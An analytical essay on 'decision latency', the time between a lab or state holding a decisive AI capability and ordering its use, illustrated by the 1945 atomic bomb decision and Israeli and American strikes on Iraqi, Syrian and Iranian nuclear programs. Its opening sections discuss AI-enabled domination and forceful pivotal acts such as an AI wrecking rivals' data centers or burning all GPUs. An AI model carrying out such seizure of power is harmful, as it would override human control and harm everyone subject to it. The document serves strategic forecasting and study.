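# How long companies and governments would take to decide to use a decisive AI capability

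## What is decision latency, and how is it measured?

Decision latency is the time between having a usable capability and giving the order to use it. It comes up in discussions of advanced AI because some forecasters expect that the first company or state to build a sufficiently powerful system could use it to stop everyone else from building one. Suppose a laboratory's tests show that its system could break into every rival's data centers and ruin the work running there. The engineers know this, but the chief executive has heard only a summary and half believes it, the board has not met, no lawyer has reviewed the results, and nobody has asked the government for permission. The laboratory could act, but nobody has given a valid order. How long it would take to get one depends on the people and offices involved, and their past decisions give some evidence of how long that would be.

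### The basic terms

The laboratory in this example holds a decisive capability, meaning one that could stop rivals' AI development or settle a strategic contest in its holder's favor. A better-known and more demanding idea is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, quotes the definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". This means a lead in power large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals, and to keep doing so. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, makes the standard relative to the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination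 may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. A laboratory that could wreck its rivals' data centers once, but would face rebuilt ones two years later, has a decisive capability but does not yet have a decisive strategic advantage.

People disagree about whether anyone will ever hold a decisive AI capability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, which it could use to stop all other AI programs by threat or by force. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor military supremacy. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's post, argued that new technologies usually spread before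 a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Estimates of decision latency therefore apply only if someone gains a decisive capability.

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). It means a single action, usually by one actor, that ends the period in which others could build catastrophic AI. His usual example is an AI system that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models. He deliberately chose a violent example because he thinks no harmless act would be forceful enough to stop a second developer from building a dangerous system some months later. Companies and states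 ordinarily require the most approvals for their most forceful acts, so the force a pivotal act requires affects how long they would take to decide on one.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed the pivotal process as an alternative to the pivotal act. It reaches the same end through many actors and legitimate institutions over time. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with devices attached that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch considered the process safer but harder to coordinate. Because a pivotal process involves many orders rather than a single dated one, its decision latency has to be measured up to the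 last order that the outcome depends on.

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many benchmark results into a single capability index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Epoch AI also found that the best models whose weights the public can download have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A single model usually stays in first place for less time than that. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. All these figures cover only models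 that their developers have disclosed, and ranking first on an index is far from having a decisive capability. Still, they give a rough sense of how long a delay must be to matter. If a lead lasts seven weeks, a month of approvals uses up more than half of it.

It is much harder to say how long a lead would have to be to prove decisive. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) judged that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. He then borrowed Christiano's suggestion that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which shortens the 30-year lead to between 0.3 and 3 years. In a later note on the version hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he concedes that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the range deserves little weight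 as an estimate. He also expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their present rate, because people would still be people, working in companies and governments. If so, boards, lawyers and ministers would probably also keep working at roughly their present pace.

### The stages and the formula

Measurement starts at readiness, the date on which tests show that the capability works. The time from readiness to the act consists of three quantities, each measured in days.

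R is recognition: the time until the people with the power to decide accept that the capability is decisive. A is authorization: the time that the approvals take, legal review included, before an order is valid. E is execution: the time between the order and the act. When each stage begins only after the one before it has ended,

time from readiness to act = R + A + E

and decision latency is this total without E, that is, R + A.

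Economists arrived at nearly the same division when they studied how quickly central banks respond to recessions. Hinshaw (1968), in *The Recognition Pattern of the Federal Open Market Committee*, describes an "inside lag" between the need for action and the action itself, made up of a recognition lag followed by a decision lag. Separate terms cover the time the action then takes to affect financial markets, and then production and employment. One study that Hinshaw discusses put the decision lag at or near zero, on the ground that the Federal Reserve has the power to act as soon as it sees the need. Few holders of a decisive AI capability would have that power, so A needs its own term.

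Approvals need not wait for readiness. Let p be the number of days by which authorization began before it. The total becomes

R + max(0, A − p) + E

where "max(0, A − p)" means the larger of zero and A − p. This is the approval work still outstanding on the day of readiness, and it cannot fall below none. Take invented figures: ten days for recognition, 30 for authorization and two for execution. In series the act comes after 42 days, and decision latency is 40. If the approvals began 20 days early, latency drops to 20. If they began 30 days early it drops to ten, and there it stays, however much earlier anyone starts. The limiting case is pre-authorization, approval given in advance for an act to follow if stated conditions arise. Even then somebody has to establish that the conditions have arisen, and that is recognition again.

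The formula assumes that any approval work remaining at readiness does not proceed until recognition is complete. This is often realistic, since a board is unlikely to approve using something it does not believe in. But lawyers and officials could in principle keep working before their leaders are convinced. Latency would then be the larger of R and A − p instead of their sum, and the formula would overstate it.

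R can be zero, because leaders who have followed a project closely may accept its importance before the decisive test. At the other extreme, according to Grace's summary, Bostrom considered that authorities might fail to notice what was going on, for instance if firms and academics with political motives fought against the idea that their research was dangerous. Rivals have recognition lags too. In the discussion under Grace's post, Daniel Filan observed that a trailing developer might need a while to conclude that its own technology would not overtake the leader's. This delay lengthens the lead and gives the leader more time to decide.

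### Three problems of measurement

Decision latency is hard to measure in real cases, first because the start date can be unclear. The atomic bomb was first tested on a known day in 1945, although officials had begun planning its use before then. An AI capability may have no such clear date. The clock could start when training ends, when an internal team first gets an alarming result, when a second team repeats it, or when somebody with authority hears of it. If a system disables an isolated copy of a rival's network, reasonable engineers could disagree about whether that shows it would disable the real one. The choice of start date changes the measured latency, perhaps by weeks.

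Even if observers agree on when the delay began, they have to infer when decision-makers recognized the change, because they can't observe recognition directly. Hinshaw describes two studies that measured the Federal Reserve's recognition lag from the same official dates for business cycle peaks and troughs after 1951. John Kareken and Robert Solow dated recognition by a change of trend in the earning assets that banks could hold, and found a lag of about 8.5 months at peaks and three at troughs. Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer graded the recorded actions of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American monetary policy, on a scale from decisive tightening to decisive easing. They found a negative lag on two of the three occasions when the economy turned toward recession, meaning the committee had acted before the turn. The Federal Reserve therefore appeared very slow or prescient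 depending on the indicator used.

Hinshaw used the committee's minutes, which had since become available, and warned that relying on policy changes alone could mislead, because the committee also acted for reasons unrelated to turning points, such as disorderly markets. Brunner and Meltzer had counted 87 policy changes between 1947 and 1960, a period for which Hinshaw examined seven turning points. Similarly, a historian studying a decisive capability can separate R from A with some confidence if minutes or memoranda survive, but can know at most their sum if only the dates of the test and the order do.

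Even the sum may be too large, because it can include deliberate waiting, when leaders have settled a decision in substance but delay it for a better moment, such as good weather, a diplomatic opening or a target's exposure. Suppose a president makes up her mind on day 5 but holds the order until day 25, when the sky clears. Anyone who knows only the start and end dates will record 25 days of deciding and attribute most of them to approvals. The formula has no term for waiting, so an estimate of R and A has to subtract it.

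Deliberate waiting could last a long time in an AI contest. Amadori and colleagues note that some who expect a decisive advantage would rather not strike at all, and would instead use a secure lead to press other states into a non-proliferation regime. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom they quote, would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States was going to win. To outsiders, months of such bargaining would look the same as indecision. The useful test is whether the order would have gone out sooner if the awaited condition had been met sooner. Records seldom make this clear, and leaders have a motive to describe hesitation afterwards as patience. Some delays fall between waiting and indecision. If acting would have serious drawbacks and the threat might still recede, a leader has good reason to put off deciding until just before it is too late. The length of that delay depends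 mostly on when the leader thinks the deadline is, so it is weak evidence of how fast the institution could have moved.

Another difficulty is that a list of completed strikes or launches leaves out every occasion on which leaders considered acting and did not. In those cases, the time to the order has no end point. Suppose three governments give the order after 10, 20 and 30 days, and a fourth deliberates for 1,000 days and drops the idea. The average for the three that acted is 20 days. Counting the fourth as 1,000 days raises the average to 265, which is still too low because the order never came. The median of all four is 25 days whether the fourth is counted as 1,000 days or longer, so the median is the safer statistic as long as more than half of the cases ended in action.

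The years after 1945 may include a case of this kind. In the discussion under Grace's post, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while only it had atomic bombs. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed over a few cities. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviets needed four more years to make their first bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. If Fox is right, the United States held a decisive capability for about four years and never ordered the attack, but if his critic is right, the capability was not decisive and the case does not count. A list of completed acts would omit it either way.

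There is some reason to think such omissions are common. According to Grace, Bostrom argued that a human group with a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely than a superintelligent AI to use it to set up a single world authority. One reason is risk aversion, since a government offered even odds of supremacy or destruction would probably decline. An average over completed acts therefore measures only how long leaders took when they did act, and it will underestimate the delay for leaders who might not act. Correcting it would require counting the times governments considered such an act and dropped the idea, many of which they have good reason to keep secret.

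## How long did the 1945 decision to use the atomic bomb take?

Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb on 25 April 1945, and the Army signed the order to use it on 25 July, 91 days later. The first successful test was on 16 July, only nine days before the order. The order followed the test so quickly because officials had done most of the deciding, and the Army most of its preparation, before anyone knew that the bomb worked.

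### From the first briefing to the halt

Planning began before Truman became president. By the end of 1944, according to the U.S. Army (1957) history of the decision, planners had a list of possible targets in Japan and a squadron of B-29 bombers trained for the job. In February 1945 the high command chose the Pacific island of Tinian as the squadron's base. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces the memorandum on the base and most of the documents that show when the later steps happened.

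Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945. On 25 April, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General Leslie Groves briefed the new president, Harry Truman, on the atomic bomb. Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which was building it. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, puts the meeting at no more than 45 minutes and doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. In his 23-page memorandum, Groves gave about 1 August as the date for the first bomb and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

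Two committees then worked in parallel. The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists set up by Groves, met from late April to choose cities. Its members wanted large urban areas that other bombers were likely to leave alone until August, so that they could easily assess the new weapon's effects. The Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, advised on the bomb's use and on atomic policy after the war. It consisted almost entirely of civilians, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), and first met on 9 May. At its meetings of 31 May and 1 June, the members agreed that the United States should use the bomb on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson reported this to Truman on 6 June.

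Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, objected. The Franck Report, written by a group under the physicist James Franck, reached the War Department on 11 June. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island. On 16 June the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel (Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) replied that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The full committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June, and Britain consented on 4 July.

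The Trinity test took place in New Mexico on 16 July, while Truman was in Potsdam, outside Berlin, to meet Stalin and Churchill. The first news reached Stimson there the same evening, and Groves's full account on 21 July. On 22 July General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, asked his deputy Thomas Handy for a draft order. Groves wrote the text, Stimson and Marshall approved it, and Handy signed it on 25 July. According to Burr, the order was apparently put in writing because senior air commanders asked for formal authority, not wanting to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city.

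Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* reproduces the full order, which went to General Carl Spaatz, commander of the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Handy told him to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as weather allowed visual bombing, and to drop further bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready. The crews planned to fly on 4 August, but bad weather delayed them, and they bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 9 August another crew failed to bomb Kokura and bombed Nagasaki instead.

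On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. The same day Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready ahead of schedule, and Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". The halt was provisional. The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British report that Truman was considering a third atomic attack hours before he received Japan's surrender.

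### Why the order came nine days after the test

Set against the date of the test, the main events fall like this:

| Date in 1945 | Event | Days from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Stimson and Groves brief Truman | −82 |
| 1 June | Interim Committee recommends use | −45 |
| 11 June | Franck Report reaches the War Department | −35 |
| 16 June | Scientific Panel replies | −30 |
| 16 July | Trinity test | 0 |
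| 25 July | Handy signs the order | +9 |
| 6 August | Hiroshima | +21 |
| 9 August | Nagasaki | +24 |
| 10 August | Truman tells his cabinet of the halt | +25 |

In the formula's terms, authorization began 82 days before readiness (p = 82), and the rest of it, together with recognition, took nine days after readiness. Roughly five of those days went to recognition. Truman had the full account of the test on the fifth day, and Stimson recorded that it gave Truman "an entirely new feeling of confidence". The remaining four days went into drafting and approving the order. This split is uncertain because Stimson believed in the bomb before the test, and was already calling it the most terrible weapon in history in April.

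If nobody had started the approvals until the test on 16 July, they might have taken 45 days, which would have put the order at the end of August. That estimate adds the 42 days from the briefing to Stimson's report of the committee's advice to the three days from Marshall's request for the order to Handy's signature. It is a better guess than the full 91 days, which would have put the order on 15 October, because officials spent much of the spring and summer waiting for a bomb. But it assumes that the committee would have kept the same pace with a finished weapon waiting.

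The nine days overstate the delay. Trinity tested a plutonium bomb, the type that destroyed Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a simpler mechanism that nobody had tested, so by a strict definition it was never ready before its use. In practice it became usable once its parts were together on Tinian. The bomb without its nuclear components arrived there on 26 July, the day after Handy signed the order, and the last components came shortly afterwards, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb*. Spaatz could act from about 3 August. The order was therefore signed before the bomb was usable, and the approvals did not delay the attack.

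Diplomacy did not delay the bombing either. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, and Truman wrote later that he had told Stimson the order would stand unless Japan gave an acceptable reply. The wait for a reply was deliberate, but the final preparations continued during it. Of the 12 days between the order and the bombing of Hiroshima, about nine passed before the earliest date the order permitted, and weather accounted for two of the other three.

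Physical preparation mattered as much as the committees. The squadron had been dropping dummy bombs on Japan, partly for practice and partly to accustom the Japanese to small groups of B-29s. Officials had also spent weeks drafting the announcement of the attack. Without a trained crew, nobody could have carried out the order issued on 25 July.

### Did Truman decide?

All these figures treat 25 July as the date of the decision. Historians dispute whether Truman decided anything that day, or on any other.

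The case that Truman made a deliberate decision rests mainly on his own words. He wrote in his journal on 25 July that the weapon "is to be used against Japan between now and August 10th", and in his memoirs he said of the order, "I had made the decision." He also recalled asking his chief advisers at Potsdam whether to use the bomb and finding that they agreed. According to the U.S. Army history, the participants remembered that meeting differently, but the final decision was Truman's alone. The historians Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, whose views Burr summarizes, also hold that he made a real decision, because he chose between kinds of diplomacy and warfare.

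Other historians think Truman inherited the decision. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans". The history site Not Even Past goes further, claiming that the most anyone can say with certainty is that Truman did not stop a process already under way. The paperwork supports this view. Handy cited the approval of the Secretary of War and the Chief of Staff, and mentioned the President only as someone who would control public statements. Nobody has found an order to bomb with Truman's signature. When asked about this in the 1960s, Groves replied that writers expected a formal presidential paper naming a place and a date, and "That is not the way it was done." Wellerstein warns that Groves was justifying himself by then, but the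 surviving documents support Groves on this point.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Truman plainly knew of the plan and approved of it. He discussed the target list with Stimson on 24 July and was "highly delighted" to get a schedule for the bombs, because he could use it to time the ultimatum to Japan. There is much less evidence that he ever treated use of the bomb as an open question, and this matters for measuring latency. If Truman made up his mind at Potsdam, the case shows a president deciding within about a week of good news. If he let an existing plan proceed, it shows how fast a bureaucracy can move when its leader's silence counts as consent, and a leader who had to sign something might have taken longer.

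It is also uncertain how well Truman understood what he was approving. In the same journal entry he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", but the order named four cities. Bernstein and others suspect that he was deceiving himself or did not grasp the weapon's power, while Wellerstein thinks he had sincerely misunderstood Stimson. Wellerstein also doubts that Truman expected two bombs within days of each other, because the schedule Truman had seen listed only the plutonium type, with one bomb ready about 6 August and the next about 24 August. On this reading, Truman knew that the bomb would be powerful well before he understood what it would do to a city, and the order went out in between.

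In a handwritten, initialed note, Truman approved the release of a press statement about the bomb: "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2". He was answering a telegram, transcribed in the Truman Library's *Stimson July 30, 1945 Memorandum and Truman's Response, Front of Memorandum*, in which Stimson asked for authority to have the White House release a revised version of the statement. The note has confused the question further because many people take it for Truman's authorization of the bombing. David McCullough, in his biography of Truman, treated it as the final go-ahead.

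Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005), from the National Archives, makes this correction but adds that the note amounted to an implied final approval of the bombing. It was approval only in the weak sense that a president who clears the announcement of an attack evidently expects and accepts the attack. Spaatz already had his order, so the bomb would have fallen on the same day even if Truman had never answered the telegram. Stimson's message reached Potsdam on 31 July, so wrongly dating the decision from Truman's reply would also lengthen the interval between test and decision from nine days to at least 15.

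Truman's clearest recorded instruction about using the atomic bomb was his order to stop. He gave it two days after Stimson briefed him on the destruction of Hiroshima. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had also offered to surrender on 10 August, so horror may not have been his only reason. He needed no committee to intervene, and he did so a week before the next bomb could have been used.

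### What happened to the dissenters

The Chicago scientists received a quick hearing, but the Interim Committee had already rejected their main proposal, a demonstration of the bomb. Arthur Compton briefed them on the committee's conclusions on 2 June, their Franck Report reached Washington nine days later, and the Scientific Panel answered it five days after that. Lawrence had suggested a demonstration on 31 May, and the committee members decided against it over lunch, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. The bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise. Oppenheimer later said of the panel, "We didn't know beans about the military situation," so it had little basis for a second opinion on the military question.

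Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had more standing because he sat on the Interim Committee. He had joined its unanimous advice but changed his mind about attacking without warning, and on 27 June he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning. His memorandum went to Stimson the next day and had no effect. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also proposed this to Truman in person. Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

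Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Franck Report, then tried to get a petition to President Truman. About 68 people signed the copy dated 17 July. They warned of an arms race and asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb, but they did not rule out military use. Truman was already in Europe and never saw the petition.

Szilard's petition, which might have reached Truman with a few more weeks, is the best evidence that the dissenters ran out of time, but the rest of the record suggests that time was the smaller part of their problem. Fear of a dud had been a main reason for refusing a demonstration. The Trinity test, three weeks before Hiroshima, weakened that fear but did not remove it, because a test on the ground could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode. Yet according to the U.S. Army history, nobody at Potsdam thought the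 question of a warning needed another look. Groves later explained that the Interim Committee existed less for its advice than to show the public that the War Department had not decided alone. If he was right, the committee could have deliberated until autumn without reaching a different answer.

Stimson's objection to bombing Kyoto, by contrast, succeeded. The Target Committee had put the city in its highest priority class, and Groves wanted to bomb it so much that he still called Stimson's veto "interference" in the 1960s. Stimson refused to have the old capital destroyed and repeated his reasons to Truman on 24 July. His argument was hardly stronger than Franck's, but he had authority over the target list and direct access to the President.

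More time could have mattered after Hiroshima. The original order covered every later bomb, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new approval, and it came one day after Stimson briefed Truman on the damage. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that tighter control from Washington could have prevented the second attack, and that the first bomb and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to bring surrender. Robert Maddox answers that without a second bomb, Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first. Either way, if each attack had required fresh approval, Truman would have had to decide on the second just as he was learning what the first had done. He might have approved it, but two days after the briefing, when he had a surrender offer, he decided against another.

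Waiting also meant more deaths, because people were still dying in the war every day. On 29 July a Japanese submarine sank the *Indianapolis*, the cruiser that had carried the Hiroshima bomb to Tinian, and nearly 900 of her crew died. But the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, 87 days after Hiroshima, so officials had time for a longer debate if any of them had wanted one.

### How far the case reaches

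The United States had been at war with Japan since 1941, so using the bomb required no new declaration of war or choice of enemy. Those are the hardest approvals in most uses of force, and they had been made years earlier. Stimson said he never heard a responsible official suggest that the bomb should not be used in that war. In peacetime, the country would still have needed those approvals, and it did not use the bomb again during the four years after the war when it alone had atomic weapons.

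Secrecy also meant that few people could veto the decision. The Army's strategic planners left the bomb out of their deliberations, and when John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, mentioned it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in June, those present were shocked. Congress had no part in the decision. Truman's Senate committee had inquired about the project during the war but stopped at Stimson's request. More people would claim a right to be consulted if a company or government could not keep its capability this secret.

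Many officials saw the bomb as a larger version of what they were already doing. American aircraft were burning Japanese cities throughout the summer, and the air force responsible planned to eliminate all the major ones by 1 January 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. Stimson instead told the Interim Committee to regard the bomb as "a revolutionary change in the relations" of man and the universe, but he still recommended using it. Lawyers and ministers would have more to argue about if an act had no precedent.

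The planners of 1945 could start approvals early because they could predict from March that a test would take place in July. Industrialists who met the Interim Committee on 1 June confirmed its view that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in the plants needed to make bombs. Ninety-one days is between 2 and 8 percent of a lead that long. A leading AI model has typically held first place for seven weeks, and the 45 days of approvals alone would take up almost all of that time.

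## How long have governments taken to strike rival weapons programs?

A company or government with a decisive AI capability would probably be acting against a rival in peacetime, unlike the United States in 1945. The nearest precedent is the preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Five such attacks by Israel and the United States are fairly well documented. The table gives four dates for each attack, although accounts conflict on several of the dates.

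| Attack | Threat identified | Decision in principle | Final order | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's reactor | 1976–78 | October 1980 | 5 June 1981 | 7 June 1981 |
| Israel on Syria's reactor | Summer 2006 | March 2007 (prime minister), August (cabinet) | 5 September 2007 | Night of 5–6 September 2007 |
| Israel on Iran | Years earlier; new intelligence in 2024 | November 2024 to March 2025 | Date chosen about two weeks ahead | 13 June 2025 |
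| United States on Iran | Years earlier | 19 June 2025 | 20–21 June 2025 | 21 June 2025 |
| United States and Israel on Iran | Years earlier | Some weeks before the order | 27 February 2026 | 28 February 2026 |

### Iraq's reactor, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France, and construction began near Baghdad in 1976. Israeli intelligence worked on the project for five years before the raid, according to Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, so it must have started almost as soon as construction did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) dates tentative planning for an attack to 1978. Meanwhile, Israel appealed to France to stop the sale, and saboteurs, probably Israeli, damaged the reactor core in a French warehouse.

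By the autumn of 1980, Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to start up between July and November 1981. This gave Menachem Begin, the prime minister, a deadline, because bombing a fueled reactor would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. He put the attack to his security cabinet on 14 October. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes an intense debate in which the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether a raid would work. Begin won approval that month, by ten cabinet votes to six according to one count, but a Reuters report in the Begin Center Diary (2012) mentions only one holdout. In the same report, the air force commander, David Ivry, recalls that approval in principle came before the detailed briefings.

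Begin gave the final order nearly eight months later. Time's *Attack* counts five successive dates for the raid. Israel dropped the first, in November, because most of the French technicians had left after war broke out between Iraq and Iran, and the Israelis assumed that work on the reactor had stopped. Begin canceled a February date after Yadin objected again, and a March date for undisclosed reasons. In May the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, wrote to Begin asking him to wait, because François Mitterrand was about to win the French presidency and might make the reactor harmless. Time puts the May date on the 10th, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it on the 17th. The Jerusalem Post's *When Armageddon loomed* reproduces the letter, which Peres dated 10 May, the day of the planned attack if Time is right.

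The plan leaked to another opposition politician on 22 May. At about the same time, Begin's office received two intelligence reports that Iraq might start the reactor in the first week of July. Begin gave the order on 5 June, and eight aircraft destroyed the reactor two days later. According to Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981), most ministers first learned of the raid at 5 p.m. that day, after the aircraft had taken off. Ivry says the full cabinet had approved the mission, so perhaps only the date was new to them.

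Israel deliberately waited for part of the eight months, since it had no reason to hurry while the site stood idle. Objections from Yadin and Peres together added perhaps two months, even though Begin already had his majority. Two days after the raid, the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, sent a cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), quoting Begin as saying that the decision was "many months" old and had met "a number of delays". Lewis accepted that Begin had only a narrow window before the reactor started up, but thought the coming Israeli election had also played some part. Begin expected to lose that election to Peres, who opposed the raid.

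### Syria's reactor, 2007

Syria began secretly building its reactor in 2001, according to *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* (Spector and Cohen). *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) reports that Israeli military intelligence found the site in the summer of 2006, although NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* dates the intelligence work from 2004. By 1 November 2006, the military analysts thought the site was probably nuclear. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, doubted that Syria had the skill to build a reactor. Its own agents settled the argument in early March 2007, four months after the analysts' assessment, by copying photographs of the building's interior from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna.

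Prime Minister Ehud Olmert saw the evidence on 8 March, according to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), or on 13 March, according to Wertman. He quickly concluded that Israel had to destroy the reactor, but the order came about six months later. He spent nearly three of those months waiting to hear whether the United States would bomb it, as he hoped.

The American government also deliberated. A CIA task force compared the stolen photographs with satellite images, and other agencies and outside experts checked the result. A secret committee drafted options, which senior officials discussed on Tuesday afternoons. All agreed that the building was a reactor. But the analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so they reported "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program. George W. Bush had invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and he felt that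 he could not attack Syria on that evidence. On 13 July, 86 days after Israel first told Robert Gates, the defense secretary, about the reactor, Bush told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy.

Israel's generals had reported in June that their forces were ready. Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in mid-June, then argued for delay. He said one of the two plans might fail to destroy the reactor and the other might start a war. Some colleagues suspected he wanted Olmert to lose office first so that he could take the credit himself. At a meeting on 1 August, a general began reading out the army's recommendation to strike. Barak ordered him to stop, and Olmert took the notes and read them aloud. A week later, most of the security cabinet was ready to act.

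On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that a journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The next day the security cabinet approved the attack with one abstention and left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. The three met straight afterwards and decided to attack that night. The bombs fell before 1 a.m. Persuading Barak and the cabinet took most of the roughly eight weeks between Bush's refusal and the order. Those weeks count as deliberate waiting if Barak really was holding out for a better plan, and otherwise as deliberation.

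### Iran, June 2025

Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu says in Ynet's *Netanyahu* that he ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear program in November 2024, just after Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defense. *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, reports that senior Israeli officials had decided by March 2025 to strike by June at the latest, with or without American help, because Iran would probably have rebuilt its defenses later in the year.

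Netanyahu said Israel's strike on Iran was first planned for late April and was delayed for operational reasons. Shih and colleagues attribute the delay to Donald Trump, who told Netanyahu in April that the United States would negotiate with Iran. Jewish Insider (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that Trump rejected an Israeli plan to strike in May that needed American support. Netanyahu set the exact date about two weeks before the attack on 13 June. American analysts had still not concluded that Iran's leader had ordered a bomb. Israel acted mainly because Iran was weak, so better intelligence would probably not have led it to strike sooner.

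Trump joined the attack eight days later. Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025) reports that he told the Pentagon to begin final planning while he was at a summit in Canada, questioned his advisers on Tuesday 17 June, and decided on Thursday. That day, as a feint, he announced that he would decide "within the next two weeks". He allowed the bombers to leave on Friday afternoon. They took off from Missouri at midnight for an 18-hour flight, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. He gave the final go-ahead on Saturday afternoon, shortly before the crews went into radio silence.

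Most of the time needed to carry out the attack therefore passed before the final order. A leader who can call off an operation after it starts can decide very late without delaying the result. Public statements can also mislead. An observer relying on the public announcement would have counted Trump as undecided for two days after he had, by most accounts, chosen to attack.

These few days followed 15 years of preparation, including hundreds of test shots for the bomb that American aircraft dropped, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025). When Trump asked whether the weapon would work, the Pentagon could tell him it was sure.

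### Iran, February 2026

The second American attack has the most detailed record, but much of it comes from anonymous sources. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* reprints a New York Times account drawn from interviews for a book. It begins on 11 February 2026, when Netanyahu came to the White House Situation Room to argue for a joint war. When he said an attack could destroy Iran's missile program within weeks and help bring down its government, Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

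American analysts reviewed these claims overnight. On 12 February they reported that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple the country's military, but that expecting an uprising and a new secular government was detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the plans for regime change "farcical". Trump said that regime change would be "their problem", but he remained interested in killing Khamenei and crippling the military. The review took a day and narrowed the aims of the war.

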